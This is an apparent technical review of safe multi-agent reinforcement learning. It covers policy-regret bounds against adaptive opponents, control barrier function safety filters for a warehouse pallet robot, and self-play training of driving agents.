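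*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar et al., 2026) shows the same problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always gets more in the current round by defecting, but each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and only 0.2 if both defect. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and get 0.6 per round, yet their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because each would have got more by defecting if the other had kept cooperating. But the other player would have copied the defection, so a player who always defected would get about 0.2 per round from the second round on. If both players minimize ordinary regret, their average play converges to mutual defection.

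Policy regret corrects the comparison by including the opponent's reaction. Let fₖ be the rule that maps the ego agent's policies in episodes 1 to k to the opponent's policy in episode k. Then

PR(K) = max over μ of Σₖ [V(μ, fₖ(μ, …, μ)) − V(μᵏ, fₖ(μ¹, …, μᵏ))]

The first term is the reward the ego agent would have received by playing μ from the start, against an opponent that reacted to μ throughout. The rule fₖ takes the ego agent's current policy as an input, so the opponent may respond to that policy within the same episode, as if the ego agent had announced it. This assumes the opponent knows a lot, but it fits a robot maker whose competitors have studied its product.

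### Memory and stationarity

Nguyen-Tang and Arora examine which restrictions on fₖ make low policy regret possible.

With no restriction on the opponent, policy regret can grow in proportion to K. The proof uses an opponent that permanently decides how to treat the ego agent based only on the policy it played in the first episode. If the pallet robot cuts in on its first crossing, the other robot never gives way to it again. The pallet robot might then lose half a point on every later crossing compared with a robot that had not cut in, and nothing it learns afterwards can change how the other robot treats it. For any learner, there is an opponent that punishes that learner's most likely opening policy. Ordinary regret is zero in this construction, so it does not measure this loss.

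A natural restriction is bounded memory, where the opponent's policy depends only on the ego agent's last m policies. This restriction is not enough even when m = 0, because an opponent that ignores the ego agent completely may still switch between its own policies. Building on Liu, Wang and Jin's simulation, Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that policy regret can be of order √(K(SA/L)ᴸ), where L is the number of policies the opponent switches between, and S and A are the numbers of states and ego actions in the hidden-state problem that the opponent simulates. With A = 4, the factor in front of √K is about 1,000 when S = L = 10 and about a million when S = L = 20.

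They then add stationarity, meaning that the opponent's rule for reacting stays the same in every episode. Policy regret can still be on the order of min{K, |Π|}, where |Π| is the number of policies available to the ego agent. In the example behind this bound, the opponent reacts favorably to only one policy. The unfavorable reactions give no information about which policy that is, so the learner has to try them all. With ten states, 20 steps and two actions, there are again about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ policies.

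Having the opponent reveal its policy after each episode does not help here, because the learner finds out only how the opponent reacts to the policy just played, not how it would react to a different one.

### Consistent opponents

To rule out such arbitrary reactions, Nguyen-Tang and Arora require the opponent to be "consistent", which informally means that it reacts similarly to similar policies. Formally, if two ego policies choose actions in the same way in a given state at a given time step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way in that state at that step. For an opponent with a longer memory, the condition applies to sequences of m policies instead of single ones.

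Consistency makes the problem far smaller because the learner only needs to find out how the opponent acts for each combination of time step, state and ego action, rather than how it reacts to each complete policy. With ten states, 20 steps and two ego actions, there are 400 combinations.

For m = 1, the proposed algorithm keeps a range of plausible responses for each combination and narrows it as it collects data. In each episode it plays the policy that would earn the most if the true responses were the most favorable ones still in the range. If they are, the policy does well. If they aren't, the learner finds out and rules them out. Policy regret is at most of order

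H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BK)

leaving out logarithmic factors, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the ego agent and the opponent. With two actions each, ten states and 20 steps, this is 3.2 million plus 16,000√K. It falls below the 20K points available after about 930,000 episodes (ignoring constants). That is a large number for a warehouse, but it is tiny next to 10⁶⁰.

If the opponent remembers several episodes (m of them), changing policy often hurts the learner, because the opponent keeps reacting to old policies. A second algorithm plays each new policy for m − 1 episodes without using the data, then keeps playing it long enough to measure the response. It also achieves √K growth, but the designer must know an upper limit on m. The bound gets worse if some combinations of state and action are rare. If one comes up in only one episode in 10,000, the main term can be 100 times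 as large as it would be if every combination came up in every episode. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable but haven't proved it.

### Which real opponents are consistent

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent, since reacting arbitrarily does not improve its own results. They offer no data on real opponents, and their argument is incomplete for games with more than one step.

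Suppose the other robot decides at step 1 whether to enter the lane, and the pallet robot decides at step 2 whether to brake for it. Two versions of the pallet robot act identically at step 1, but only one brakes at step 2. If the other robot is self-interested and knows which version it faces, it will enter in front of the one that brakes and wait for the one that doesn't. Its action at step 1 therefore differs even though the pallet robot's does not, which violates the definition. Any opponent that plans ahead can violate it in the same way.

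A relaxed form of the condition allows the opponent's responses to differ slightly. If the natural logarithm of the ratio between corresponding action probabilities never exceeds ζ, policy regret increases by a term of order ζK. This bound is useful when ζ is small. If the other robot enters 90% of the time in front of one version and 10% in front of the other, ζ is about 2.2. The extra term is larger than the 2K points available in a two-step game, so the guarantee no longer limits regret.

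The condition suits opponents that react to their immediate situation. A robot programmed to brake whenever the gap falls below two metres meets it trivially, since its policy does not depend on the ego agent's policy. This probably describes many commercial robots between software updates, as long as the ego agent can observe everything the rule depends on. If the robot brakes less readily after an unobserved series of delays, the learner faces a hidden-state problem again. A fleet operator who adjusts the right-of-way rule at each crossing every night, based on how the pallet robot behaved there, would also count as consistent.

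A racing driver who gives up one corner to gain an advantage at the next would not meet this requirement. Neither would a driver who sees a company's cars yield at one junction and starts cutting in front of them everywhere, because the driver's behavior at later junctions depends on the ego agent's policy at the first. An opponent that is still learning fails the earlier requirement of stationarity, since its reactions change over time.

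Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that an early deviation can affect play long after m rounds, even if every player has a short memory, because each reaction triggers another. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake, they take turns defecting forever, even though each remembers only one round. Their 2026 paper therefore proposes a form of policy regret in which the comparison policy can itself react to past play and change over time. In the worst case, this regret also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the paper still has to restrict how strongly the players' strategies depend on history.

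### When neither side sees everything

In the games above, both agents see the full state. Robots often don't, because shelves block their view and sensors are noisy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √K result to games where each side gets only partial observations and the opponent may act on information that the ego agent never sees.

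The result needs two main assumptions. First, any difference that matters in the environment's dynamics must show up in the ego agent's observations within a fixed number of steps. This excludes environments like the lock, where observations reveal nothing until the last step. Second, the opponent's reactions must vary smoothly. At each step, its action probabilities may change by at most a constant times the change in what it would expect the ego agent to do at that step, given what the opponent has seen.

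Smoothness is more flexible than exact consistency because it also covers policies that are close to each other, but it excludes opponents that switch abruptly. In the game of Chicken from the first section, a driver who plays a strict best response goes straight if the ego driver goes straight 9.9% of the time, and swerves at 10.1%. The jump stays the same size as the two figures approach 10%, so no constant can bound it relative to the gap between them. A human driver whose choices are somewhat noisy near the threshold would fit the assumption better. The other robot in the two-step lane example still violates it, because the pallet robot's expected behavior at step 1 is the same in both versions while the other robot's response differs.

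The algorithm plays one policy per block of episodes. The first block lasts at most 2 episodes, and the limit doubles with each block. The algorithm discards the data from the start of each block, while the opponent is adjusting. After each later episode, it checks whether the data still fit the optimistic model it used to choose the policy, and ends the block early if they don't. Without this check, the same approach on a fixed schedule can commit to a bad policy for a large share of all episodes. Arora gives an example that satisfies all the assumptions where this makes the expected policy regret at least K/4.

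The method also handles opponents whose memory fades gradually. If the weight of past policies shrinks by 10% per episode and the ego agent plays 10,000 episodes, it must wait about 100 episodes after each change of policy for the opponent to settle.

Arora also proves that √K growth is the best possible. In the proof's example, the opponent always does the same thing and the learner only has to find the best of d routes, one of which gives a reward slightly more often than the others. Policy regret is still at least of order √(dK). With ten routes and 10,000 episodes, that is about 316 points.

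The paper gives human drivers, traders and computer attackers as motivating examples, but its theorems don't establish that any of them react smoothly. The guarantees also don't account for computing time, and finding the best policy is extremely hard in general, even when the learner knows the dynamics and the opponent's responses. Opponents that change how they react and games with more than two players remain open problems. The pallet robot faces both problems, since it shares its lane with robots from two firms that may update their software at any time.

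### Why low regret is not safety

The impossibility results concern the worst opponent for each learner, so they don't imply that an ordinary warehouse robot takes a million encounters to understand. Most robots slow down before they stop, which reveals part of their strategy early. A designer can also often assume that their behavior depends on a few quantities, such as distance and speed. The results matter more for an opponent that deliberately hides its response until the decisive moment. One example is a racing team that never shows its late defensive move in practice, which behaves much like the lock.

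The positive results have a different limitation. They add up reward over many episodes, so low total regret can still include serious accidents. If each collision reduces reward by one point and nothing else goes wrong, a regret of 100 over 10,000 crossings allows 100 collisions, all of which could happen in the first 100 crossings.

Raising the penalty for a collision does not fix this. The bounds apply to rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so they have to be scaled up with the largest possible loss. If the penalty is 1,000 points instead of one, the bound is also 1,000 times as large and allows just as many collisions.

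The algorithms can even make accidents more likely while they learn. The optimistic method assumes the best about responses it hasn't tested, so the pallet robot may drive into the lane because it hasn't yet ruled out that the other robot will brake. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's method for opponents with longer memories tries to bring about every combination of state and joint action, including the one in which the pallet robot enters the lane while the other robot keeps going. For each combination in turn, it looks for the policy most likely to produce it and plays that policy repeatedly.

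## Learning how cautious a safety filter should be

An agent that learns by trial and error needs something to stop it from trying the most dangerous actions. Control engineers often put a safety filter between the learner and the motors. The filter passes on the learner's proposed action if it meets a safety condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. The filter relies on a model of how the robots move, so it doesn't need recordings of past encounters. But someone has to decide how cautious the filter should be, and the best setting depends on how the other agents behave.

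### The barrier condition

In discrete time, the usual condition is

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(sₜ)

where h is the function from the first section that is at least zero in safe states. If some available action meets this condition in every safe state, h is a control barrier function (CBF). The barrier coefficient γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the largest share of the remaining margin that the agent may use up in one step. At h = 0.5, γ = 0.2 requires the next h to be at least 0.4, while γ = 0.8 requires only 0.1. With γ = 0 the margin may never shrink, and with γ = 1 the agent may use all of it at once.

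Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL*, a paper on training a humanoid robot, that a constant coefficient γ keeps the margin h above a geometrically shrinking curve. If h starts at 0.5, after five steps it is still at least 0.16 with γ = 0.2, but it could be as low as 0.00016 with γ = 0.8.

The coefficient doesn't have to be constant. Berducci and colleagues prove that it can depend on the state, as long as the filter can always find an action that meets the condition. Applying the condition repeatedly, back to the start of the run, gives

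h(sₜ) ≥ (1 − γ(sₜ₋₁)) h(sₜ₋₁) ≥ … ≥ (1 − γ(sₜ₋₁)) ⋯ (1 − γ(s₀)) h(s₀) ≥ 0

Every factor is between 0 and 1 and the run starts with h(s₀) ≥ 0, so the product cannot be negative. If γ is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 in turn, a margin that starts at 0.5 stays at or above 0.4, then 0.08, then 0.04. A learner can therefore choose γ freely at every step without breaking the guarantee. The proof requires only an action that meets the condition, so it holds even if the filter doesn't find the nearest such action.

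It assumes that the filter predicts the next state correctly and that a suitable action always exists. Either assumption can fail when the other agents' strategies are unknown.

### A barrier for two robots

The distance to the nearest robot minus half a metre, the example of h in the first section, is a poor barrier for the pallet robot. Acceleration changes the robot's speed in the next step but its position only in the step after that, so the filter has no influence on the next distance. The barrier has to take speed into account. For their robot task, Berducci and colleagues use one from Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*:

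h = Δp·Δv / ‖Δp‖ + √(a_max(‖Δp‖ − D_s))

Here Δp and Δv are the differences between the two robots' positions and velocities, a_max is the hardest the ego robot can brake, and D_s is the clearance it must keep. There is one such barrier for each other robot. The first term is the rate at which the distance between the robots grows, so it is negative when they approach each other. If they are a distance d apart and closing at speed v, then h ≥ 0 means that

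d − D_s ≥ v²/a_max

This is twice the braking distance. A robot that brakes at a_max takes v/a_max seconds to stop closing and averages a closing speed of v/2 over that time, so it covers v²/(2a_max). Cheng and colleagues multiply the braking time by the initial speed instead of the average. An exact barrier would have √(2a_max(‖Δp‖ − D_s)) as its second term. At a closing speed of 2 m/s and a braking limit of 2 m/s², their barrier requires 2 m beyond the clearance, although the robot needs only 1 m.

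The extra metre adds delay when the other robot holds its speed. As a side effect, it lets the ego robot stop in time if the other robot speeds up towards it at up to half of a_max.

For example, suppose that D_s is 0.5 m and a_max is 2 m/s². The other robot is 2.5 m away and the two are closing at 1.5 m/s, so h is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 m/s. The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After a time step of 0.1 s, the distance would be 2.35 m and h would be 0.22. With γ = 0.8, the filter requires h to be at least 0.1, so it lets the action through. With γ = 0.2, it requires at least 0.4 and cuts the acceleration to about 0.24 m/s².

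### When the prediction is wrong

This calculation assumes that the other robot keeps its current velocity. Berducci and colleagues' filter assumes the same about every opponent in both their tasks.

Suppose that the other robot instead accelerates steadily towards the ego robot at 2 m/s². With γ = 0.8, the true h after the first step is 0.02, which the filter did not predict. Even if the ego robot then brakes as hard as it can, h is −0.08 after the second step. With the more cautious setting of γ = 0.2 and the same emergency braking, h stays positive until the fourth step, 0.2 seconds later than with γ = 0.8.

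A robot that could predict a single opponent perfectly would have little need for this reserve and could set γ close to 1. A lower γ mainly protects against errors in the model, and the right amount of protection depends on who else is in the lane.

Too much caution can also keep the ego robot from reaching its goal, as some settings did in the first section. When Berducci and colleagues compared fixed coefficients in simulation, the best value changed with the number of other robots and the clearance they kept. One reason is that the other robots react to the ego robot, so a hesitant robot may face different traffic from an assertive one, with others blocking its way or making room.

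### When no action is good enough

With several opponents, the filter may have no solution. Suppose the pallet robot is standing in a narrow lane between two racks while robots approach from both ends at 2 m/s, each 2.5 m away. Both barriers are at zero. To keep both from falling below zero, the pallet robot would have to accelerate away from each robot at about 1 m/s² or more, but it can't do both because the two accelerations are in opposite directions. Changing γ doesn't help, because (1 − γ) × 0 is zero for any γ.

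Berducci and colleagues deal with such cases through slack variables, which let the filter fall short of the condition at a price. The condition becomes

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(sₜ) − σ

with σ ≥ 0, and the filter minimizes the change to the proposed action plus a penalty on σ. It can then always return an action, but the proof above no longer guarantees safety whenever σ is above zero.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, prove a lower bound on h for robots that control their speed directly. In the notation used here, h never drops below −σ/γ if the true shortfall in each step is at most σ. The shortfalls don't accumulate, because the condition pulls h back towards zero once it is negative. With σ = 0.02, the lowest possible h is −0.1 for γ = 0.2 and −0.025 for γ = 0.8. Outside the safe set, a higher γ is stricter because it requires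 a faster return. A learner that lowers γ because the situation looks dangerous may therefore slow its recovery.

When robots control their acceleration instead, as the pallet robot does, even a single obstacle can leave the filter without a solution. Gadipudi and colleagues give the example of a robot already coasting towards the obstacle too fast for any permitted acceleration to meet the condition. They use slack variables in this case too.

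Another option is to prevent the conflicts. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues) trains robots to stay out of encounters that involve more than two of them. When robots still get close, the system picks out the pairs that most urgently need to correct course, and a safety filter adjusts their actions. In tests with small drones and in simulations of dense air traffic, this reduced conflicts with little loss of efficiency. But the method relies on robots that learn to coordinate, and the pallet robot can't train the other firms' robots to keep their distance from one another.

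*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists ensuring that a solution exists and avoiding deadlock as two unsolved difficulties for filters that enforce barriers strictly. In a deadlock, every robot satisfies its safety condition by waiting, so none makes progress.

### How ASRL learns the coefficient

Berducci and colleagues call their method ASRL, for adaptive safe reinforcement learning. It trains a policy and a rule for choosing γ together. At each time step, the ego robot goes through four stages:

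1. An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses the last five observations into a vector z.
2. The policy head, a second network, uses z to propose an action.
3. The safety head, a third network, uses z to choose γ for this step.
4. The filter looks for the action closest to the proposal that meets the barrier condition with this γ, and the robot carries it out.

Training aims for the highest expected reward J_R that satisfies the chance constraint J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the probability of a violation during a run. ASRL combines the two into a single score,

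J_R − λJ_C

where λ ≥ 0 is a penalty weight. It alternates between improving the networks for the current λ and adjusting λ.

To improve the networks, ASRL runs some episodes and works out an advantage A for each action, which measures how much better things went than a separate network had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Let r be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. The reward part of the update maximizes the average of

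min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2, an action with A = 1 earns no further credit once it is 20% more likely than before. This keeps one lucky batch of episodes from changing the policy too much. ASRL calculates a similar term for collisions from separate advantages, multiplies it by λ and subtracts it. It also adds a small bonus for randomness, so that the robot keeps exploring.

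The update doesn't require a model of the opponents' strategies, because it uses only what happened in the episodes. It also lets the safety head learn about delayed effects. For example, if a low γ makes the robot wait and another robot then blocks it, the lost reward counts against that choice of γ.

The penalty weight follows a PID rule, which takes its name from the proportional, integral and derivative terms that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. At update k,

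λₖ = max(0, K_P Δₖ + K_I Iₖ + K_D δₖ)

Here Δₖ is the amount by which the violation rate exceeds d, Iₖ is the running total of these excesses (reset to zero if it would go negative), and δₖ is the change in the violation rate since the last update. The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D.

Suppose that d is 0.05, the gains are 10, 2 and 5, and the violation rate has just fallen from 0.12 to 0.10. If the running total is now 0.25, then λ = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the rate then drops to 0.04, λ falls to −0.1 + 0.48 − 0.3 = 0.08. A rule that used only the running total would lower the penalty only from 0.5 to 0.48, which could make the robot needlessly cautious. Berducci and colleagues chose the PID rule because traditional penalty methods tend to overshoot and oscillate in this way.

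In the experiments, the cost signal counts collisions, whereas the chance constraint applies to h falling below zero. The barrier reserves twice the braking distance, so a robot can leave the safe set and return without hitting anything. A policy could therefore stay within its collision limit and still violate the chance constraint.

### What the experiments found

Berducci and colleagues tested ASRL in the robot task described in the first section and in a car-racing simulator. In the races, two cars started ahead of the ego car and followed a reference line. Each drove at a random multiple of the line's speed profile, with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The cars in the 2023 preprint were slower, with a mean multiple of 0.60. The ego car's reward was proportional to its distance ahead of the others.

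The researchers compared ASRL with six established methods for safe reinforcement learning, averaging over three runs. The four on-policy methods, which learn only from episodes played with the current policy, struggled to meet the cost limit in either task. The other two, which can reuse older experience, met the limit in the robot task but performed poorly there. One of them slowly approached near-optimal results in racing.

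ASRL reached high rewards quickly in both tasks and stayed close to the cost limit. In racing, it started below the limit and moved up towards it. In the robot task, it started above the limit and gradually came down towards it, so early in training the robot collided more often than the designers wanted, even with the filter in place. That would be a reason not to start training in a working warehouse.

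None of the six rival methods had a barrier filter, so they had to learn from collisions what ASRL's filter calculates from physics. The comparison therefore supports combining a filter with learning, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of learning γ.

In a second experiment, Berducci and colleagues replaced the learned policy with a fixed controller, so that only the filter's coefficient, γ, was learned. They compared this with a filter using a fixed coefficient and with an "optimal-decay" filter, which adjusts the coefficient at each step to keep the filter's problem solvable. Because both of these filters depend heavily on their initial setting, they ran each for 100 episodes at each of ten settings. The two performed about equally well, and the learned coefficient did better than either. This suggests that keeping the problem solvable at each step is not enough, because that adjustment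 doesn't account for whether the robot eventually reaches its goal.

However, the reported averages for the two conventional filters include their worst settings. A designer with the same simulator could try ten settings and keep the best one, which would be a stronger baseline. The main comparisons also don't test a learned policy behind a filter with a fixed γ. Such a test would show how much the safety head adds to the complete system.

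### Unfamiliar opponents

Berducci and colleagues then raced the trained car against opponents it had not met in training. Each scenario had ten starting positions with the trained car behind the others, and a race ended after a collision, a completed lap or 60 seconds. Although the car had trained against only two opponents, its average rank was better than third with up to eight. With nine or more, its average rank was worse than fourth, which they attribute to the time limit.

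They also changed how the opponents drove. The car beat opponents that steered towards open gaps and was competitive, even at high speeds, against ones that sampled many possible paths and chose among them. They didn't test on unfamiliar tracks, arguing that high-speed racing rewards strategies that closely fit a particular track.

These results are encouraging for racing performance but are much weaker evidence about safety. They measure final rank, not how often the car would collide with unfamiliar opponents. Ten starts per scenario would also be too few to estimate the collision rate, since even with no collisions, the true rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

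The larger limitation is that the researchers wrote the training opponents, so their own assumptions take the place of the missing data. If every simulated robot tries to avoid collisions, a high γ works well because the others make room, and the safety head can learn to rely on this. A real robot that never makes room may look the same as the simulated ones over the first few observations. The filter would correct the mistake only late, because it also assumes that the other robot will hold its course.

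A similar concern applies to the racing cars, which are described as following a line at a set pace. The ego car therefore could not learn in training how a driver blocks an overtaking move. Training against a wider range of opponents, which the next section covers, addresses this gap only for behavior that a person or algorithm generates.

ASRL also needs a designer who can write down a suitable h. Berducci and colleagues focus on systems where the action affects h within one step. Systems that respond more slowly would need several coefficients, so the learner would have more to choose at every step and exploration would be harder.

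### Measuring how unpredictable the others are

At ten steps per second, ASRL's five-state memory covers less than half a second of behavior, so a robot that cut in front of the pallet robot a minute ago would look the same as one that has always waited.

Older methods adapt to the particular agents around the robot. Cheng and colleagues, whose barrier ASRL borrows, also estimate how far the other agents may depart from the filter's prediction. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and an error band, which is narrower in situations similar to those already observed. The filter then requires an action that meets the barrier condition for every motion within the band. In the earlier example with γ = 0.2, suppose the band includes accelerations of up to 1 m/s² by the other robot. The ego robot, which could previously accelerate at up to 0.24 m/s², now has to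 brake at 0.76 m/s² or more.

In their simulations, about half of the other agents headed for their goals without trying to avoid collisions, while the rest avoided them to varying degrees. The ego robot didn't know which were which. The plain barrier often failed, and the version with error bands was much more likely to keep the robot safe. ASRL uses the same simulator but leaves out the error bands and relies on the learned γ to account for the uncertainty. This makes ASRL's caution harder to inspect, because an engineer can check an error band against another robot's motion, but γ reflects everything that affected reward and collisions in training.

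The bands only partly solve the problem of missing records, because although they adjust to the current situation while the robot is running, Cheng and colleagues fit the model's underlying settings beforehand, using interaction data. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the ego robot can accelerate in any direction relative to the others. They say a car at rest fails this requirement, though a moving car would probably meet it.

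*Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) needs even less prior data but makes stronger assumptions. The robot estimates the other agents' policies from their actions and, without a barrier filter, avoids moves that could lead to a jointly unsafe state. To make this feasible, Zhu and colleagues assume that all agents share one reward function and that each follows a mixture of two standard exploration rules, which leaves only three unknown numbers per agent. These assumptions could suit rovers surveying the same terrain, but rival firms' robots have different goals.

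### Adjusting caution to trust

Where Cheng and colleagues adjust the prediction, Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, adjust the coefficient. They work in continuous time, where the barrier condition limits the rate of change of h:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

For short time steps of length Δt, α corresponds to γ = αΔt. With steps of 0.1 s, α = 2 per second gives γ = 0.2.

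They distinguish three kinds of agent. A cooperative agent always acts so that the barrier condition holds for some α. An uncooperative agent pursues its own task as if the ego robot weren't there. An adversarial agent always moves in ways that don't increase h. A rival firm's robot that reliably brakes is therefore cooperative, even though it shares no goals with the pallet robot.

A robot often can't tell from observation alone whether another robot is cooperative, because a cooperative robot may look uncooperative when a third robot crowds it. Parwana and colleagues therefore rate each neighbor on a continuous scale of trust, based on the margin by which its motion satisfies the barrier condition. The ego robot keeps a separate α for each neighbor and raises it as trust grows. In their motivating example, another robot is about to cross the ego robot's path. With a poorly chosen fixed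 α, the ego robot backs away and makes a long detour, whereas with a trust-based α it slows down, lets the other robot pass and continues.

Unlike ASRL, this method needs no training population, because its evidence comes from the robot in front. Parwana and colleagues prove that the safe set stays forward invariant while α changes, but only for a single barrier constraint and unlimited acceleration. The pallet robot in the narrow lane has more than one constraint and limited acceleration, so the proof does not cover it. The trust score is based on past behavior, so it offers little protection against an agent that behaves well until the decisive moment.

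Berducci and colleagues object that the trust method requires the ego robot to know the other agents' actions in advance, and that someone still has to design how the coefficient responds to trust. The first objection seems too strong, because Parwana and colleagues state that the agents don't know one another's control inputs. Each agent does need perfect measurements of everyone's state and an estimate of how the others will move, with a known limit on the error. It could learn that estimate from past observations, or use the other robot's last velocity and a limit on how quickly that velocity can change. The limit on velocity change is still prior knowledge about the other robot, but it is much easier to obtain than a record of its strategy.

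### Newer methods for uncontrolled agents and for teams

More recent barrier methods differ in how many of the agents they control. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a team of robots that share their surroundings with agents they don't control, such as pedestrians or human drivers. The robots communicate with their neighbors, and each estimates where every agent is, including the uncontrolled ones. Each robot then applies its own version of the shared barrier, with an adjustable correction for errors in its estimates. Peng and colleagues prove that if every robot satisfies its own barrier condition, the shared condition holds too, even without help from the uncontrolled agents.

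The proof requires no data on how the uncontrolled agents behave. It assumes that at least one team member can observe each of them, that messages can reach the whole team, and that every agent's steering and acceleration are limited, though the team need not know the limits. The team must also start out safe, and every member must know the current value of h. These conditions are reasonable for a fleet in a warehouse, and Peng and colleagues illustrate the method in a simulation. The method mainly helps agents that can pool what they see, so a lone robot among uncontrolled agents benefits less.

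Other recent methods assume that the designer controls every agent. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two levels. At the upper level, vehicles learn which skill to use next for the good of the group, and at the lower level, each learns to carry out that skill while staying within its safety barriers. In simulated road networks with conflicting routes, the method achieved success and safety rates of at least 95%. The upper level depends on the vehicles having learned to cooperate, so these rates can't be used to predict how the method would perform in traffic with rivals.

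Some designers want to switch the filter off after training to save computing time. For a team of 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' central filter checks 190 pairs and takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, about a third of the time available. The case for switching the filter off is weaker for a lone ego robot, whose filter checks only the 19 pairs that include it.

Removing the filter is risky because a filter that prevents every accident also keeps the learner from learning which actions would cause one. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a standard learner with the filter on, and it collided in 98% of episodes without it. During training, the filter had turned many dangerous proposals into the same safe action, so the learner never learned to avoid proposing them. ASRL avoids this failure by keeping its filter on during use, but its design does not ensure that the policy head would be safe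 by itself.

Yang and colleagues address the problem by adding a reward for proposals that already satisfy the barrier. Their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter at run time, but it faced no opponents. When Gadipudi and colleagues tried this approach on teams of three robots with limited sensing, the robots collided in up to 44% of episodes. Their own method learns only from the actions that the filter allowed, and it also imitates the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states. With this method, robots with limited sensing had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. Teams of three robots with a full view of the scene and four obstacles to avoid still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes. A policy trained with three robots also ran in teams of up to twenty, and it had no collisions in teams of up to eight.

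Gadipudi and colleagues' bound on the collision probability requires the artificial states to include every region that the robots will enter in use, with no region too rare compared with how often the robots go there. Since every robot runs the same policy, the designers can measure this coverage and add states where needed. When the pallet robot shares the lane with other firms' robots, the states it encounters also depend on strategies that its designer has never seen.

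## Creating varied opponents to train against

ASRL's simulated robots had random safety distances, but they prepared the policy only for the kinds of opponent that the simulator could produce. To produce more kinds without recordings of other agents, designers have four main options. They can randomize an opponent's parameters, let the policy play copies of itself, build a population of best responses, or train adversaries to make the ego agent fail. Most of the evidence below comes from driving, where researchers have trained policies on enormous amounts of simulated traffic and tested them among unfamiliar vehicles.

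### Random parameters

A common model of another vehicle is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed v and its gap s to the vehicle ahead. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, write it as

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where a is the acceleration on an open road, v₀ the desired speed, s\* a safety margin and δ an exponent, usually 4. Take a robot with a = 1 m/s² and v₀ = 2 m/s that is driving at 1 m/s. If its gap is twice the safety margin, it accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 m/s². If the gap equals the margin, it brakes very gently, at 0.06 m/s². By drawing a, v₀ and s\* at random, a designer gets hurried and timid robots from a single formula.

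All of these robots slow down as the gap closes and follow the center of their lane. No setting makes one swerve to block an overtaking car.

Randomizing opponents' goals produces a wider range of behavior than randomizing their movements. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network to drive under many different reward functions. Each simulated driver drew ten random reward weights at the start of an episode, and the network took those weights as an input. Fixing the weights then selects a driving style, such as the aggressive, normal and cautious styles used in the study. In scenes with a lot of interaction, a rule-based planner scored lowest among the cautious drivers because they kept yielding and blocked its way, a problem that a designer who considered only aggressive opponents would miss.

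A wide range of reward weights doesn't guarantee a wide range of behavior. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) drew the penalty for leaving the road uniformly between 0 and 1. Vehicles with very low penalties left the road more often, but raising the penalty above 0.25 made no difference, so about three quarters of the draws added no variety in this respect. Random rewards also miss opponents whose behavior serves no goal, such as a robot with a faulty sensor.

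### Playing against copies

In self-play, one policy controls every agent in the simulation. The learner faces weak opponents at first and stronger ones as it improves, without anyone having to program them.

The simplest form of self-play, in which a learner trains only against its latest copy, can cycle through the same policies. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Whenever training stops, some opponent can beat the resulting policy every round. Training against earlier copies as well helps prevent this.

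Self-play has a deeper problem in general-sum games, because a strategy from one equilibrium can fail against a partner who plays another, as in Chicken. In two-player zero-sum games, it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds. Most of self-play's successes have come in variants of zero-sum games, as *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out, while driving is probably general-sum and involves many agents.

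Suppose two robots meet head-on, and each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. A robot trained against copies of itself (self-play) might learn to keep left. It would then score 1 every time against its copies but 0 against any robot that keeps right, and longer training would only make it more likely to keep left.

### GIGAFLOW

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of self-play driving. The team, working at Apple, built a simulator, GIGAFLOW, that ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. They put the cost at under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the run.

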